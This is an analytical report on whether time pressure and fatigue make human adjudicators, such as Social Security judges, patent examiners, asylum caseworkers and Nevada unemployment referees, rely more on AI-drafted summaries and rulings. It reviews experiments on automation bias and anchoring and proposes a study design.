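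In the early afternoon the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, and incoming calls go to nurses on either shift more or less at random. By then, the morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked about half an hour and taken four. The morning nurses' ratings were 0.07 of a level higher on average, equivalent to rating one call in 14 a level higher. The margin of error ran from no difference to about 0.15 of a level. The morning nurses were hardly more likely to choose their usual rating (odds ratio 1.07, margin of error 0.94 to 1.20). In a separate comparison, nurses approaching a break after a run of calls with little time in between did not differ in the expected direction from nurses who had just had a break.

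Andersson and colleagues reported that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the expected one. That ratio depends heavily on how large an effect they thought possible. Their calculation treated a ten-level shift as unremarkable, although the scale has only five levels, and allowing for such large effects makes a tiny observed effect look like stronger evidence for no effect. In a rough recalculation that expects effects of about d = 0.2, the size the study was meant to detect, the evidence on urgency ratings for the overlapping shifts is about evenly balanced. The other three main tests still favour no effect, by factors of roughly 2 to 15. The margins of error are a better guide than these ratios, and they rule out an effect of d = 0.2 on urgency ratings in both comparisons.

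A researcher could easily have taken a pattern in the same records as evidence of decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at about 8 a.m., 19.3% at about 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think different people call at different hours, partly because ordinary clinics close in the evening.

### Falling back on a habit

These records show whether decisions moved towards a *default*, meaning the choice that takes the least effort or leaves things as they are. The default was refusal for the judges and the safe or usual rating for the nurses. The records do not show how often anyone accepted a suggestion. A criminologist and a social worker sat on each parole board to advise the judge, but Danziger and colleagues' data do not include their recommendations.

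A decision-maker's default can differ from the tool's suggestion. If a referee refuses most appeals and tiredness draws her towards her usual answer, she will be more likely to reject a draft ruling in the claimant's favour and more likely to sign one that recommends refusal. Her overall rate of accepting drafts could rise or fall, depending on how often the tool recommends what she usually decides. The claimants harmed would be those whose cases received a wrong draft that matched her usual decision.

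Andersson and colleagues derived their predictions from a theory that when gathering information takes more effort, people gather less of it and rely more on what they already believe. If an official already believes the tool is usually right, the theory predicts more reliance on its drafts. The nurses had no drafts, so their results don't test that prediction.

Financial analysts are a closer comparison, because the consensus of other analysts is much like a suggested answer. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, including one of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which making many forecasts in a day was associated with lower accuracy and more use of rules of thumb. David Hirshleifer and colleagues reported in 2019 that one of these rules is to stay closer to the consensus. Fatigue may not fully explain these results, because an analyst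 with less time for each company has good reason to give the consensus more weight, and the easier forecasts may not be spread evenly over the day.

### Checking less as the aid keeps being right

Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment also shows that checking can decline in people who are alert. On average, participants checked about as thoroughly in the third block with the aid as in the first. The decline appears only after splitting the 16 people who received the wrong diagnosis during the day into those who followed it and those who didn't.

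The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings during that session, and they opened fewer as it went on. The nine who caught the mistake had opened 94.9% and kept checking. When checking the wrong diagnosis, the seven opened 61.5% of the readings and the nine opened all of them. The seven may have been less careful to begin with, since they checked less overall, and their experience with the aid may have made them less careful still.

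The readings they did open probably made the diagnosis look sound. An official who opens three of five documents and finds that they agree with the draft may feel that she has verified it. Her log would show activity in every file, so a supervisor would have to know which documents mattered to notice any change.

Careful people can also end up here by learning sensibly from experience. In the earlier example of a referee's two-minute check, the check caught 60% of wrong drafts and an uncaught error was worth 100 minutes to her. On those figures, checking pays as long as she believes that more than one draft in 30 is wrong. Suppose she starts from the Nevada contract's standard of nine right drafts in ten and treats it like a record of ten drafts with one error. After n more drafts in which she finds nothing wrong, her estimate becomes

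estimated error rate = 1 / (10 + n)

The estimate reaches 1 in 30 after 20 drafts, and after 21 she stops checking. Suppose that 5% of the drafts are wrong. She notices 60% of those, so each draft has a 97% chance of passing without her noticing an error, and 21 drafts in a row have a 53% chance (0.97^21). More than half of such referees would therefore stop checking after 21 drafts, although checking is still worthwhile at the true error rate.

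One noticed error raises her estimate considerably, to 2 / (10 + n), which doesn't fall below 1 in 30 until she has passed 50 drafts. This may partly explain why Parasuraman and colleagues' participants caught more of the cockpit computer's misses when its reliability alternated, since every bad stretch gave them new reasons to look.

The calculation does not account for tiredness, so a rested referee and one who has been up all night would stop checking at the same draft, unless sleepiness makes the tired referee more cautious, as it seems to have made the students. Experiments with current AI tools provide little evidence about this kind of learning because they are short. Participants used the tools for 20 minutes in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment and for at most 30 minutes in Zhi and colleagues'.

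### Rare errors

Even people who keep checking find a smaller share of the errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with people who searched cluttered images for a target, much as a luggage screener does. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

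People seem to stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they want more evidence before they report a target. Both habits are sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, because 99 images in 100 contain no target.

Some of the laboratory misses may be slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests they had got used to pressing the "no" key and sometimes pressed it too fast. Hasty key presses are a less likely explanation for radiologists' misses. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and 30% when the same mammograms were mixed into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

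If these rates held for drafts, a more accurate tool would still benefit claimants. Suppose referees review 1,000 drafts. If one draft in ten is wrong and they miss 16% of the errors, they sign 16 bad rulings. If the tool improves until only one draft in a hundred is wrong and they miss 30% of the errors, they sign three. But the rates come from pictures that people search in seconds, and may be quite different for documents that take several minutes to read. Still, a reviewer's catch rate can get worse while the number of bad rulings falls, so an office that tracks only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion.

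A referee who reviews 20 drafts a day with a 1% error rate sees a wrong draft about once a week, and she won't notice all of them. Airport security systems address the same problem by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons among the real bags, partly so that screeners keep finding things. An office could plant one wrong draft a day in each referee's queue, as long as it removed the planted drafts before anyone sent them out. That would raise the share of wrong drafts in her queue from 1% to about 6% and show the office how many of the planted drafts she catches late in the afternoon.

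## How much time high-volume adjudicators have

A Social Security judge in the United States who meets the official target has roughly two and a half to three and a half hours for each disability appeal, including the hearing. A patent examiner near the top of the pay scale has about half as long for each application as one near the bottom. These officials have far more time than a pathologist with a ten-second countdown, but they have far more to read. Some offices now use language models to write summaries or drafts to speed up their work.

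### Disability judges and their files

When the Social Security Administration (SSA) turns down a claim for disability benefits, the claimant can eventually ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides cases independently. In 2007 SSA's chief judge asked every full-time judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions and dismissals a year to reduce a backlog. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no record of how SSA had chosen those numbers. SSA officials said that most judges had already been issuing at least 500. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) put the share at 43% for 2007, although that figure includes judges who worked only part of the year.

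A full-time year has about 1,800 working hours after leave and public holidays. A judge who issues 500 dispositions therefore has 3.6 hours for each, and one who issues 700 has 2.6. In that time she has to read the file, hold the hearing, write instructions for the ruling and edit the draft. Dismissals are quick, so the cases she decides get a little more time, but meetings and training use up some of the extra.

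The target has stayed the same since 2007 while the files have grown. The average file had 166 pages in 2008 and 940 in 2020. If a judge did nothing but read, she would have this much time for each page:

| | 166 pages (2008) | 940 pages (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 dispositions a year | 78 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 700 dispositions a year | 56 seconds | 10 seconds |

Judges told GAO they could not skim case files, because a few sentences in hundreds of pages of medical notes can decide a case. Some pages are duplicates, but a judge doesn't know which until she has looked at them. Agency officials said many judges had found efficient ways to review large files within the rules.

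The judges' union commissioned its own study of how long a case takes. According to Social Security News (2016), a blog about the agency, the study estimated that a judge needed more than seven hours for a file of 652 pages, the national average in 2014, and had 2.5. At seven hours each, 500 cases would take 3,500 hours, or almost two working years. But the estimate comes from a non-random sample of only 31 judges, and the union's later officials told GAO that they could not vouch for it.

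It is also hard to reconcile with what judges did. In 2019, 81% of judges available all year issued at least 500 dispositions. Some may have done so in their own time, since 19 of the 54 judges in a GAO survey said unpaid work or forfeited leave greatly affected whether they met the target. Still, most judges must have finished the average case in much less than seven hours. GAO's figures don't show how much of each file they read.

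These judges also work with drafts. After the hearing, the judge decides the case and sends instructions to a decision writer, usually a lawyer or paralegal, who drafts the ruling. The agency's targets give the judge seven days to edit the draft and one day to sign it. She has already decided the case, so she is checking whether the draft matches her decision. The Nevada referee, by contrast, receives a draft that proposes the outcome.

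Judges in seven of GAO's 13 discussion groups said that drafts often contained errors, from misspelled words to missing sections, and that a bad draft could take hours to fix. Judges in three groups partly blamed the writers' own targets. The agency raised the writers' minimum output from 70% of the national average in 2017 to 95% in 2019. If those judges are right, tighter targets lead to more errors in drafts and leave judges less time to find them.

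In 2016 the agency ran a pilot in which senior attorneys summarised files with more than 1,000 pages of medical records, picked out the key medical opinions and noted whether a quick approval was possible. The agency suspended the pilot that December to work on a backlog of unwritten decisions, before it had enough data to tell whether the summaries helped. The British Home Office now uses a language model to produce similar summaries.

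### Goal or quota

The judges' union sued over the target, arguing that it interfered with the independence federal law guarantees to administrative law judges. The union said a quota would push judges towards awards, which are faster to write than refusals because a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal and the ruling doesn't have to withstand a court's scrutiny.

Writing for a federal appeals court in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, Judge Richard Posner (2015) rejected the suit. For the sake of argument he treated the target as a quota, and he accepted that hurry could lower the quality of decisions. He compared the judge to a worker deboning chickens on a sped-up conveyor belt. But he held that the law does not protect judges from the incidental effects of a genuine production target. He thought a 15-minute limit on hearings might be different, because it could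 violate claimants' right to due process.

In practice, a judge can lose her job for falling short of the target. California Social Security Attorney (2015), a disability lawyer's blog, reports that another federal court upheld the removal of a judge for low output. The lawyer estimates that a judge sits for about 23 weeks a year, after holidays, leave and alternate weeks off the bench. She would have to get through about 22 cases in each of those weeks to issue 500 dispositions a year, and about 30 to issue 700.

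GAO looked at the three agencies with the most judges of this kind after the SSA. These agencies hear appeals about Medicare, veterans' benefits and labour disputes, and unlike the SSA, none of them set a target for individual judges. Department of Labor officials called such targets unrealistic because the cases vary so much.

The pressure on Social Security judges has eased since 2019. A 2022 union agreement ended the rule that judges had to schedule a certain number of cases to work from home. Another that year limited how many cases with very large files an office could schedule for a judge in one day without her approval. In August 2024, agency officials told GAO that most judges had missed the target for several years because there were too few hearings to schedule, and that the agency did not hold them to it. The officials still called the target reasonable and said it could become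 relevant again if the workload increased.

The workload has since increased. Pending disability hearings rose from about 281,000 to 358,000 in the year to September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). That is well below the 2016 peak of more than a million. If the agency still had the roughly 1,350 judges it had in 2021, each would have about 265 cases waiting, or about half a year's work at the lower target.

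It is harder to establish whether speed changes the decisions. Posner mentions evidence that the judges who decide the most cases also award benefits more often. In 2010, judges issued between 1 and 3,620 dispositions each, and the share of claims they allowed ranged from 8.6% to 99.7%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2017). The judge with 3,620 dispositions would have had about half an hour for each, working normal hours.

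A judge who is inclined to award benefits will finish more cases because awards take less time to write, so these figures don't show that hurry makes judges generous. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to follow one person whose time per case changes while the mix of cases stays the same, which is possible with patent examiners.

### The same examiner with fewer hours

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application, based on the field of technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10% to 15%. There are five promotions between grade 7 and grade 14, so cuts of 13% each would leave about half the original hours (0.87^5 = 0.50).

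Promotion therefore changes how much time an examiner has. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions and recorded which applications they granted. They expected examiners with less time to grant more, because rejecting an application requires finding earlier inventions that resemble the new one and explaining why they rule out a patent. An examiner who runs out of time to search has less to base a rejection on.

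Lemley and Sampat (2009), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, had found that more experienced examiners were more likely to grant patents. But experience comes with other differences. Strict examiners may leave the office sooner, examiners may change their views as they learn, and senior examiners may get better applications. According to the patent law blog Written Description (2014), some of Lemley and Sampat's results suggested that the pattern wasn't only due to which examiners stayed.

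Frakes and Wasserman dealt with each of these. They compared each examiner with herself over time, which removes any lasting difference between strict and generous examiners. The office assigns applications largely without regard to whether they deserve a patent, so promotion shouldn't bring an examiner easier ones. To account for learning, they controlled for years of experience. Suppose an examiner grants 60% of applications in her fifth year and 64% in her sixth, after a promotion. If colleagues who reached their sixth year without a promotion went up by only 1 point, the other 3 points of her increase are associated with the promotion.

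In their summary, Frakes and Wasserman report that grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points between grade 7 and grade 14, as examination time fell by about half. That is about 2 to 4 points per promotion. They estimate that the patent office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as many hours as those at grade 7. They also found signs that the extra patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the additional time at lower grades had been preventing mistakes.

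This is the best field evidence that less time changes official decisions, but a promotion brings higher pay and perhaps less supervision as well as fewer hours per application. An examiner may also be promoted partly because she has started to grant more, since granting is quick and raises her output. Controlling for experience doesn't rule out these explanations. Halving the time changed the result, on balance, for at most 19 applications in 100.

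The study can't show whether hurried examiners rely more on suggested answers, because the examiners received none. The patent text written by an applicant's lawyer is a kind of proposal, but examiners at every grade receive it, so there is no comparison group without it. Testing whether time pressure amplifies reliance on suggestions requires four groups, with more or less time and with or without a suggestion. The study has only the two groups without a suggestion.

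Those two groups are still useful to anyone who later studies AI tools in such an office. Suppose a patent office introduced a program that recommends granting or refusing, and cut examiners' hours in the same year. Examiners would agree with more of its recommendations to grant even if none of them looked at its output. The same problem would arise wherever one outcome takes less work than the other, though it would not always favour the applicant, since the quicker ruling on the Israeli parole boards was a refusal.

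Whether examiners should have more time is a separate question. Mark Lemley, one of the researchers behind the earlier study, argued in 2001 that it is better to leave detailed checks to the courts, because so few patents matter enough for anyone to sue over or license. Frakes and Wasserman, drawing on their data, recommend that the office reconsider how it cuts examination time when examiners are promoted. Lemley's argument would not carry over easily to unemployment benefits or asylum. A bad patent may do no harm for years, but a claimant who wrongly loses her benefits is affected at once and has to appeal to correct the mistake.

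### Summaries of asylum interviews

British asylum caseworkers also deal with long documents, since one interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. To shorten the work, the Home Office tested its interview summaries in 2024, and a chat-based search tool that finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in the applicant's country.

In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than those without, a saving of 32%. This implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one, so caseworkers did not replace the transcript with the summary. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. If both savings held when the tools were fully in use, and could be added together,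 they would come to an hour per case. The Home Office does not give a target for decisions or the total time a case takes, so it isn't clear what share of the work that hour would be.

The savings are rough estimates. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the department chose offices that were available to take part. The summary pilot had 334 logged cases with the tool and only 95 without it. The comparison group had 15 people in each of two phases.

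Before caseworkers saw the summaries, technical specialists checked them for accuracy and removed the faulty 9%. The 23 minutes also leave out the time this took. Because caseworkers never received the rejected summaries, the pilot could not measure how many of those errors they would have caught.

Finding errors in a summary would take time, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. In follow-up interviews, some caseworkers said this was why they had saved very little time. This suggests that the people who check most carefully save the least time, and that the average saving of 23 minutes depends partly on how much checking people skip.

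The Home Office also had reviewers check the quality of a sample of decisions from both groups, and a similar share passed in each. This is weak evidence that quality was unaffected, because the sample was small and included no cases that had started from a faulty summary. Even if the reviewers had examined every logged case, and 85% of decisions had passed in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 8 percentage points either way.

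The evaluators interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but caseworkers can't report an omission they never noticed, so interviews could hardly have revealed overreliance. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey after the first phase, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the summary's information, and only 42% thought it gave them the right amount.

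The department's main safeguard is that a person decides each claim. A more specific rule requires caseworkers who use the search tool to open the full country report as well. Minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that decision makers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim, according to *Asylum* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. That is true of the final decision, but it leaves open how much the summary shapes it. According to a legal opinion that EIN, an immigration law information service, reported on in 2026, both tools write new text for the decision maker to consider, whereas an index would only help her find the original.

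In November 2025 Norris said that all asylum decision makers could use the search tool and that the department planned to introduce the summaries everywhere in the new year (Parallel Parliament). In another answer in March 2026, he still described both tools as ones the department had piloted (Parallel Parliament). Open Rights Group asks in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) for any later version to come with comprehensive guidance for caseworkers. The Home Office's own evaluators recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before introducing them fully and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards.

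### Drafts for Nevada's referees

Nevada's tool does more of the work than the Home Office's because it writes the ruling. A Nevada official first estimated that reviewing a hearing and writing a decision took three hours on average, compared with five minutes for the tool, according to The Nevada Independent. By March 2026 the state's employment department was saying that the work took anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours without AI.

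If a person needs 10 to 30 minutes to review a draft, as the department expects, the time the tool saves depends on the case. If a ruling takes three hours by hand, a 10-minute review saves 94% of the referee's time and a 30-minute review saves 83%, so the referee can check a complicated case carefully and still save most of the time. If a ruling takes 10 minutes by hand, even the shortest review saves no time.

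On these figures, an office would have time for careful reviews even with a large backlog. Writing 40,000 rulings, about as many as were waiting after the pandemic, would take 120,000 hours at three hours each, or about 67 working years. Reviewing 40,000 drafts at 30 minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 working years, and at 10 minutes each it would take fewer than four. The department can't easily clear such a backlog by hiring more referees, its information officer told Route Fifty, because they need specialised knowledge of state and federal law. Referees must also issue a written decision in each case within 30 days.

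In its award submission, Nevada DETR also claimed to have "consistently exceeded" federal standards for timeliness. That claim and the 75% cut in turnaround time are both hard to interpret, because the tool was not yet in use in March 2026. The department's director said that teaching it to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected. The 75% may come from tests, in which case it does not show how long referees take when a claimant's benefits depend on the ruling.

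The department tested the tool by running old appeals through it to see whether it reached the right decision. The tool sometimes cited the wrong law and did not always gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The director told The Nevada Independent that both problems had been fixed. Missing information can lead to omission errors and is harder for a referee to notice than a citation to the wrong law.

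The contract's 90% accuracy standard also depends on human reviewers, since a ruling counts as correct if state workers judge it correct. If they failed to notice during testing that the tool had left out a document, its measured accuracy would be too high. Unlike a referee with a new case, they could compare the tool's ruling with the one the office had already made on the old appeal. But the referee has the advantage of having run the hearing and heard the witnesses before the draft arrives.

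Two state workers take part in the process, but state senator Skip Daly doubts this will be enough. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent. A later opinion piece in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, says that the department has now introduced the tool and that claimants cannot opt out.

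## How far the experiments apply to adjudicators

Each pressure in the experiments has a rough counterpart in an adjudicator's office, but the two differ in ways that could make officials rely on drafts more or less than volunteers do. For example, an experimenter can hurry a volunteer for half an hour, while Social Security judges have had the same yearly target since 2007.

| Pressure in the laboratory | Counterpart at work | What the experiments lack |
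|---|---|---|
| Countdown of seconds or minutes | Production quota or target | Months of pressure, consequences for missing the target, freedom to take time from one file and spend it on another |
| Second task on the same screen | Parallel files, telephone calls and messages | Gaps of hours or days before a person returns to a file |
| One night without sleep | Long weeks, sometimes with unpaid evenings | Many slightly short nights in a row, and a queue that leaves no quiet minutes for extra checks |
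| Session of 20 minutes to four hours | Daily caseload, month after month | Hundreds of sound drafts that teach a person to trust the tool |

### Why officials might rely on drafts more

The most obvious reason the experiments may not fully apply to adjudicators is that adjudicators can be under pressure for long periods. According to Hockey's theory, extra effort can hide the effects of pressure in a short session, and none of the experiments described here lasted long enough to show what happens when people can no longer keep up that effort.

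Drafts also give reasons, while most anchoring experiments give participants only a number. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) describes a leading account of anchoring, in which people first consider whether the number could be right, and this brings supporting facts to mind. So a judge who hears a demand for a long sentence thinks of what makes the crime serious. A drafted ruling lists the supporting facts for her, and it may leave out facts that don't support it. But a referee who has time can check written reasons, for example by looking up a statute that the draft cites.

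Real files are also much longer than the material in experiments. Bystranowski and colleagues classed a written case description as "rich" if it had more than 1,000 words, or two to three pages. The average Social Security disability file had 940 pages in 2020. An official can't keep that much in mind while checking a draft against it, so verification is far more complex than in most experiments.

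Finally, officials often don't find out about their mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company that owns the debt can ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling without a contest. If a court employee overlooks a fault in the request, there is usually no opponent to point it out.

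### Expertise

Experience may not protect officials from anchoring. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich and colleagues asked legal professionals to decide on a sentence after seeing a sentencing demand. The sentences moved towards the demand even when the participants had set it themselves by throwing dice. Neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect.

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals. In studies that compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, the anchoring effect was 0.49 standard deviations among professionals and 0.64 among lay people. In studies that compared high with low numbers, it was 0.84 and 0.94. Professionals anchored slightly less in both comparisons, but the differences could easily be chance. The professional group included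 244 law students, and there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the overall effect in the comparison with people who saw no number from 0.58 to 0.40.

The analysis did not examine time limits, so it can't show whether judges anchor more when hurried. The closest test with experts is Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, in which participants gave slightly more weight to the AI's estimate under a countdown.

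Expertise may help more with drafts than with sentencing demands. No fact in a file shows that a robbery deserves 34 months instead of 30, but an experienced referee may know that a draft cites the wrong law. *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases* argues that repeated exposure to immigration appeals gives judges the tools to oversee the agency more effectively, although their policy preferences affect how they use them. But knowing the law doesn't help an official notice a document that the draft never mentions. In research by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

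### Accountability, reasons and appeal

An official is answerable for her decisions in a way that an online participant is not. Whether this reduces automation bias seems to depend on what she is answerable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people showed less of it when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An audit of rulings is similar to being held accountable for accuracy. Under a quota, an official is accountable for how many cases she closes, and this result gives no reason to expect that to make her more careful.

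Imposing accountability had less effect on professional pilots. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier and colleagues found that it did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A supervisor might not be able to make adjudicators feel accountable by announcing an audit.

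In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable for their performance.

Scrutiny can also discourage people from using good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a study of workers' concern for their image, those in the "Public" condition followed AI recommendations 4.3 percentage points less often than the comparison group, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. If an office monitors how often officials accept drafts, they could change sound drafts to show that they are thinking for themselves.

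Many officials also have a legal duty to give reasons. This should protect claimants, because an official who has to explain a refusal may notice that the evidence doesn't support it. A drafting tool weakens this safeguard by writing the explanation for the official. In Nevada, for example, referees can meet the duty by signing the tool's draft.

The right to appeal is a partial safeguard that mainly exposes wrong refusals. An official who worries about appeals may therefore check drafts that refuse a claim but sign those that grant one without checking them. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, which draws on a study of Social Security disability cases, proposes that courts analyse data from agency appeals to improve their oversight.

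Unlike most participants, officials can also decide how to divide their time. A referee with 100 minutes for 20 drafts can spend two minutes on each of 15 simple ones and still have 14 minutes for each of the other five. A countdown that restarts with every case makes this impossible, so experiments that use one may overstate the harm from a daily target. But the referee has to recognise the difficult cases, and a draft that leaves out the doctor's letter may make a difficult case look simple.

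### Two appeals courts with too many cases

Some of the best evidence on how busy officials treat proposed answers comes from American appeals courts, where judges review trial court rulings, so each ruling works as a suggestion. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) tested whether growing caseloads had made these courts more deferential to trial courts, as Judge Posner and others suspected.

In 2002 the US government set out to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases. Its immigration appeals board doubled its output, and far more people took the board's decisions to the federal appeals courts. Most of these cases went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40%, while caseloads in the other courts changed much less.

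Huang left the immigration cases out of his results because their quality had probably changed along with their number. He examined ordinary civil appeals instead, such as copyright and civil rights disputes. Immigration cases never pass through the trial courts, so they could affect the outcomes of civil appeals only by taking up the appeals courts' time. After the surge, the two busy courts overturned trial court rulings in civil cases less often, while the rate in the other courts stayed about the same.

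The Second Circuit had an earlier crisis in 1998, when five of its 13 seats were empty. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up and rose again after the Senate filled four of them. A change in the judges' politics can't easily explain both the fall and the rise, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

A busier court affirmed trial court rulings more often, but this doesn't establish amplification, because there was no comparison group of judges without a suggestion. Appeals courts are also supposed to defer to trial courts on questions of fact. A hurried judge may affirm because that is the normal outcome, even if the trial judge's reasoning didn't influence her. Huang did not establish whether the additional affirmed rulings were wrong, and his data don't show whether judges, clerks or court procedures were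 responsible for the increase.

The study also supports the concern about missing feedback. Civil appeals had become less likely to succeed in the two courts, but the number filed declined gently, as it did elsewhere. Most litigants probably didn't know that their chances had fallen.

### Law students with real court files

Worledge and colleagues' experiment comes closest to an official reviewing an AI's work on a real file. Their tool uses a language model to check whether a request for a default judgment meets seven requirements, for example that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explains why and links to the passage it relied on. The files averaged about 55 pages.

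The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the tool. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with a ten-minute countdown for each. Students with the tool judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and were 25.9% faster. They saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, so a case with seven requirements took them about 4.3 minutes instead of 5.8.

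How much the tool helped depended on the kind of defect. In 18 reviews, the company had asked for more than it was entitled to. Students found 11 of these without the tool and 17 with it. Of the defects that should have blocked the judgment, they found 8 of 11 without it and 9 of 11 with it. Of the defects in the debtor's address, they found 13 of 19 without it and 12 of 19 with it. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they followed some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right.

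Everyone had the same ten minutes, so the experiment didn't test the effect of time pressure. The court's own attorneys have about four minutes per case, which is roughly what students with the tool took and much less than the others needed. So a four-minute limit would cut more from the work of people without the tool. Worledge and colleagues expect that those people might miss more defects, which would increase the tool's advantage. But students with the tool might stop opening the passages it cites, and they would then catch fewer of its errors.

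The court's record suggests that its reviewers miss many defects. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to block the judgment. The students did better, but they had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of time.

A shorter limit would also require a change to the software, which recorded every unanswered requirement as satisfied when time ran out. With four minutes per case, many approvals could come from unfinished reviews, and people would appear to have become less critical. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show how staff use the tool once they are familiar with it.

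### Errors that get through

Even a reliable measure of how many wrong drafts officials catch would not show whether drafts do harm. In an invented example, a tool drafts 10,000 rulings, and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. If officials catch 60% of the wrong ones, 200 errors pass. If pressure cuts the catch rate to 45%, 275 errors pass. The extra 75 errors can't simply be attributed to relying on drafts, because hurried officials would make more mistakes without drafts too.

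The relevant comparison is with the errors the same officials would make on the same 10,000 cases without drafts, in the same amount of time. The table shows two offices that use the same tool and catch the same share of its errors.

| Errors per 10,000 cases (invented) | Enough time | Too little time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With drafts, either office | 200 | 275 | 75 |
| Without drafts, office that makes many errors | 600 | 900 | 300 |
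| Without drafts, careful office | 180 | 220 | 40 |

In the office that makes many errors, drafts prevent 400 errors when officials have enough time and 625 when they don't. In the careful office, drafts add 20 errors when officials have enough time and 55 when they don't. Time pressure lowers the catch rate equally in both offices, but it makes drafts more useful in the first and more harmful in the second.

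An office may introduce drafts to shorten the time for each case, so both change at once. The careful office would then go from 180 errors to 275. Of the 95 extra errors, 40 would come from the hurry alone, 20 from the drafts alone, and 35 from amplification. A manager who compared the error rates before and after couldn't tell how many of the extra errors came from each cause.

The example also assumes that officials never spoil a sound draft. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 9,500 sound drafts, they would add 95 errors. Pressure might reduce this number by leading officials to change fewer drafts.

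In the flight simulation described in Skitka's report *Automation*, students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. But across all 100 events, students with the computer responded correctly to about 89 and the others to about 84. A researcher who looked only at the six failures would have concluded that the computer made people worse at the task.

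Simulations can't settle the matter either, because they have to assume the rate at which staff catch errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food benefit cases. Adding AI-generated flags to risk scores made the simulated reviews cheaper in most places under a range of assumptions, including different rates at which staff correct errors. The study leaves open whether AI can find errors reliably enough in practice.

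### A test that would settle the question

The missing experiment would use real officials, realistic files and planted errors, and would vary the officials' caseload independently of whether they receive a draft. For example, unemployment referees could work through closed appeals at either 10 or 20 files a day, with or without a draft in each file. Working hours and the mix of cases would be the same in all four conditions. The pressure would come from the number of files, and referees could still divide their time as they liked.

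Some of the planted errors should be easy to check, such as a citation to the wrong law, and others hard, such as a missing doctor's letter. The referees who receive no drafts need to judge the same cases, so that the researchers can compare the drafts' effect at 10 and at 20 files a day. The researchers also need to count referees' errors when the draft is sound, to see whether the tool does more good than harm.

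Every referee should work under all four conditions, in random order. If each condition had different referees, differences between the referees could hide the effect of a draft. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that asylum and immigration judges differ enormously in their rulings even when courts assign cases to them at random. Referees may carry habits from a hurried period into a calmer one, so each condition should last for weeks, and the first few days of each should not count.

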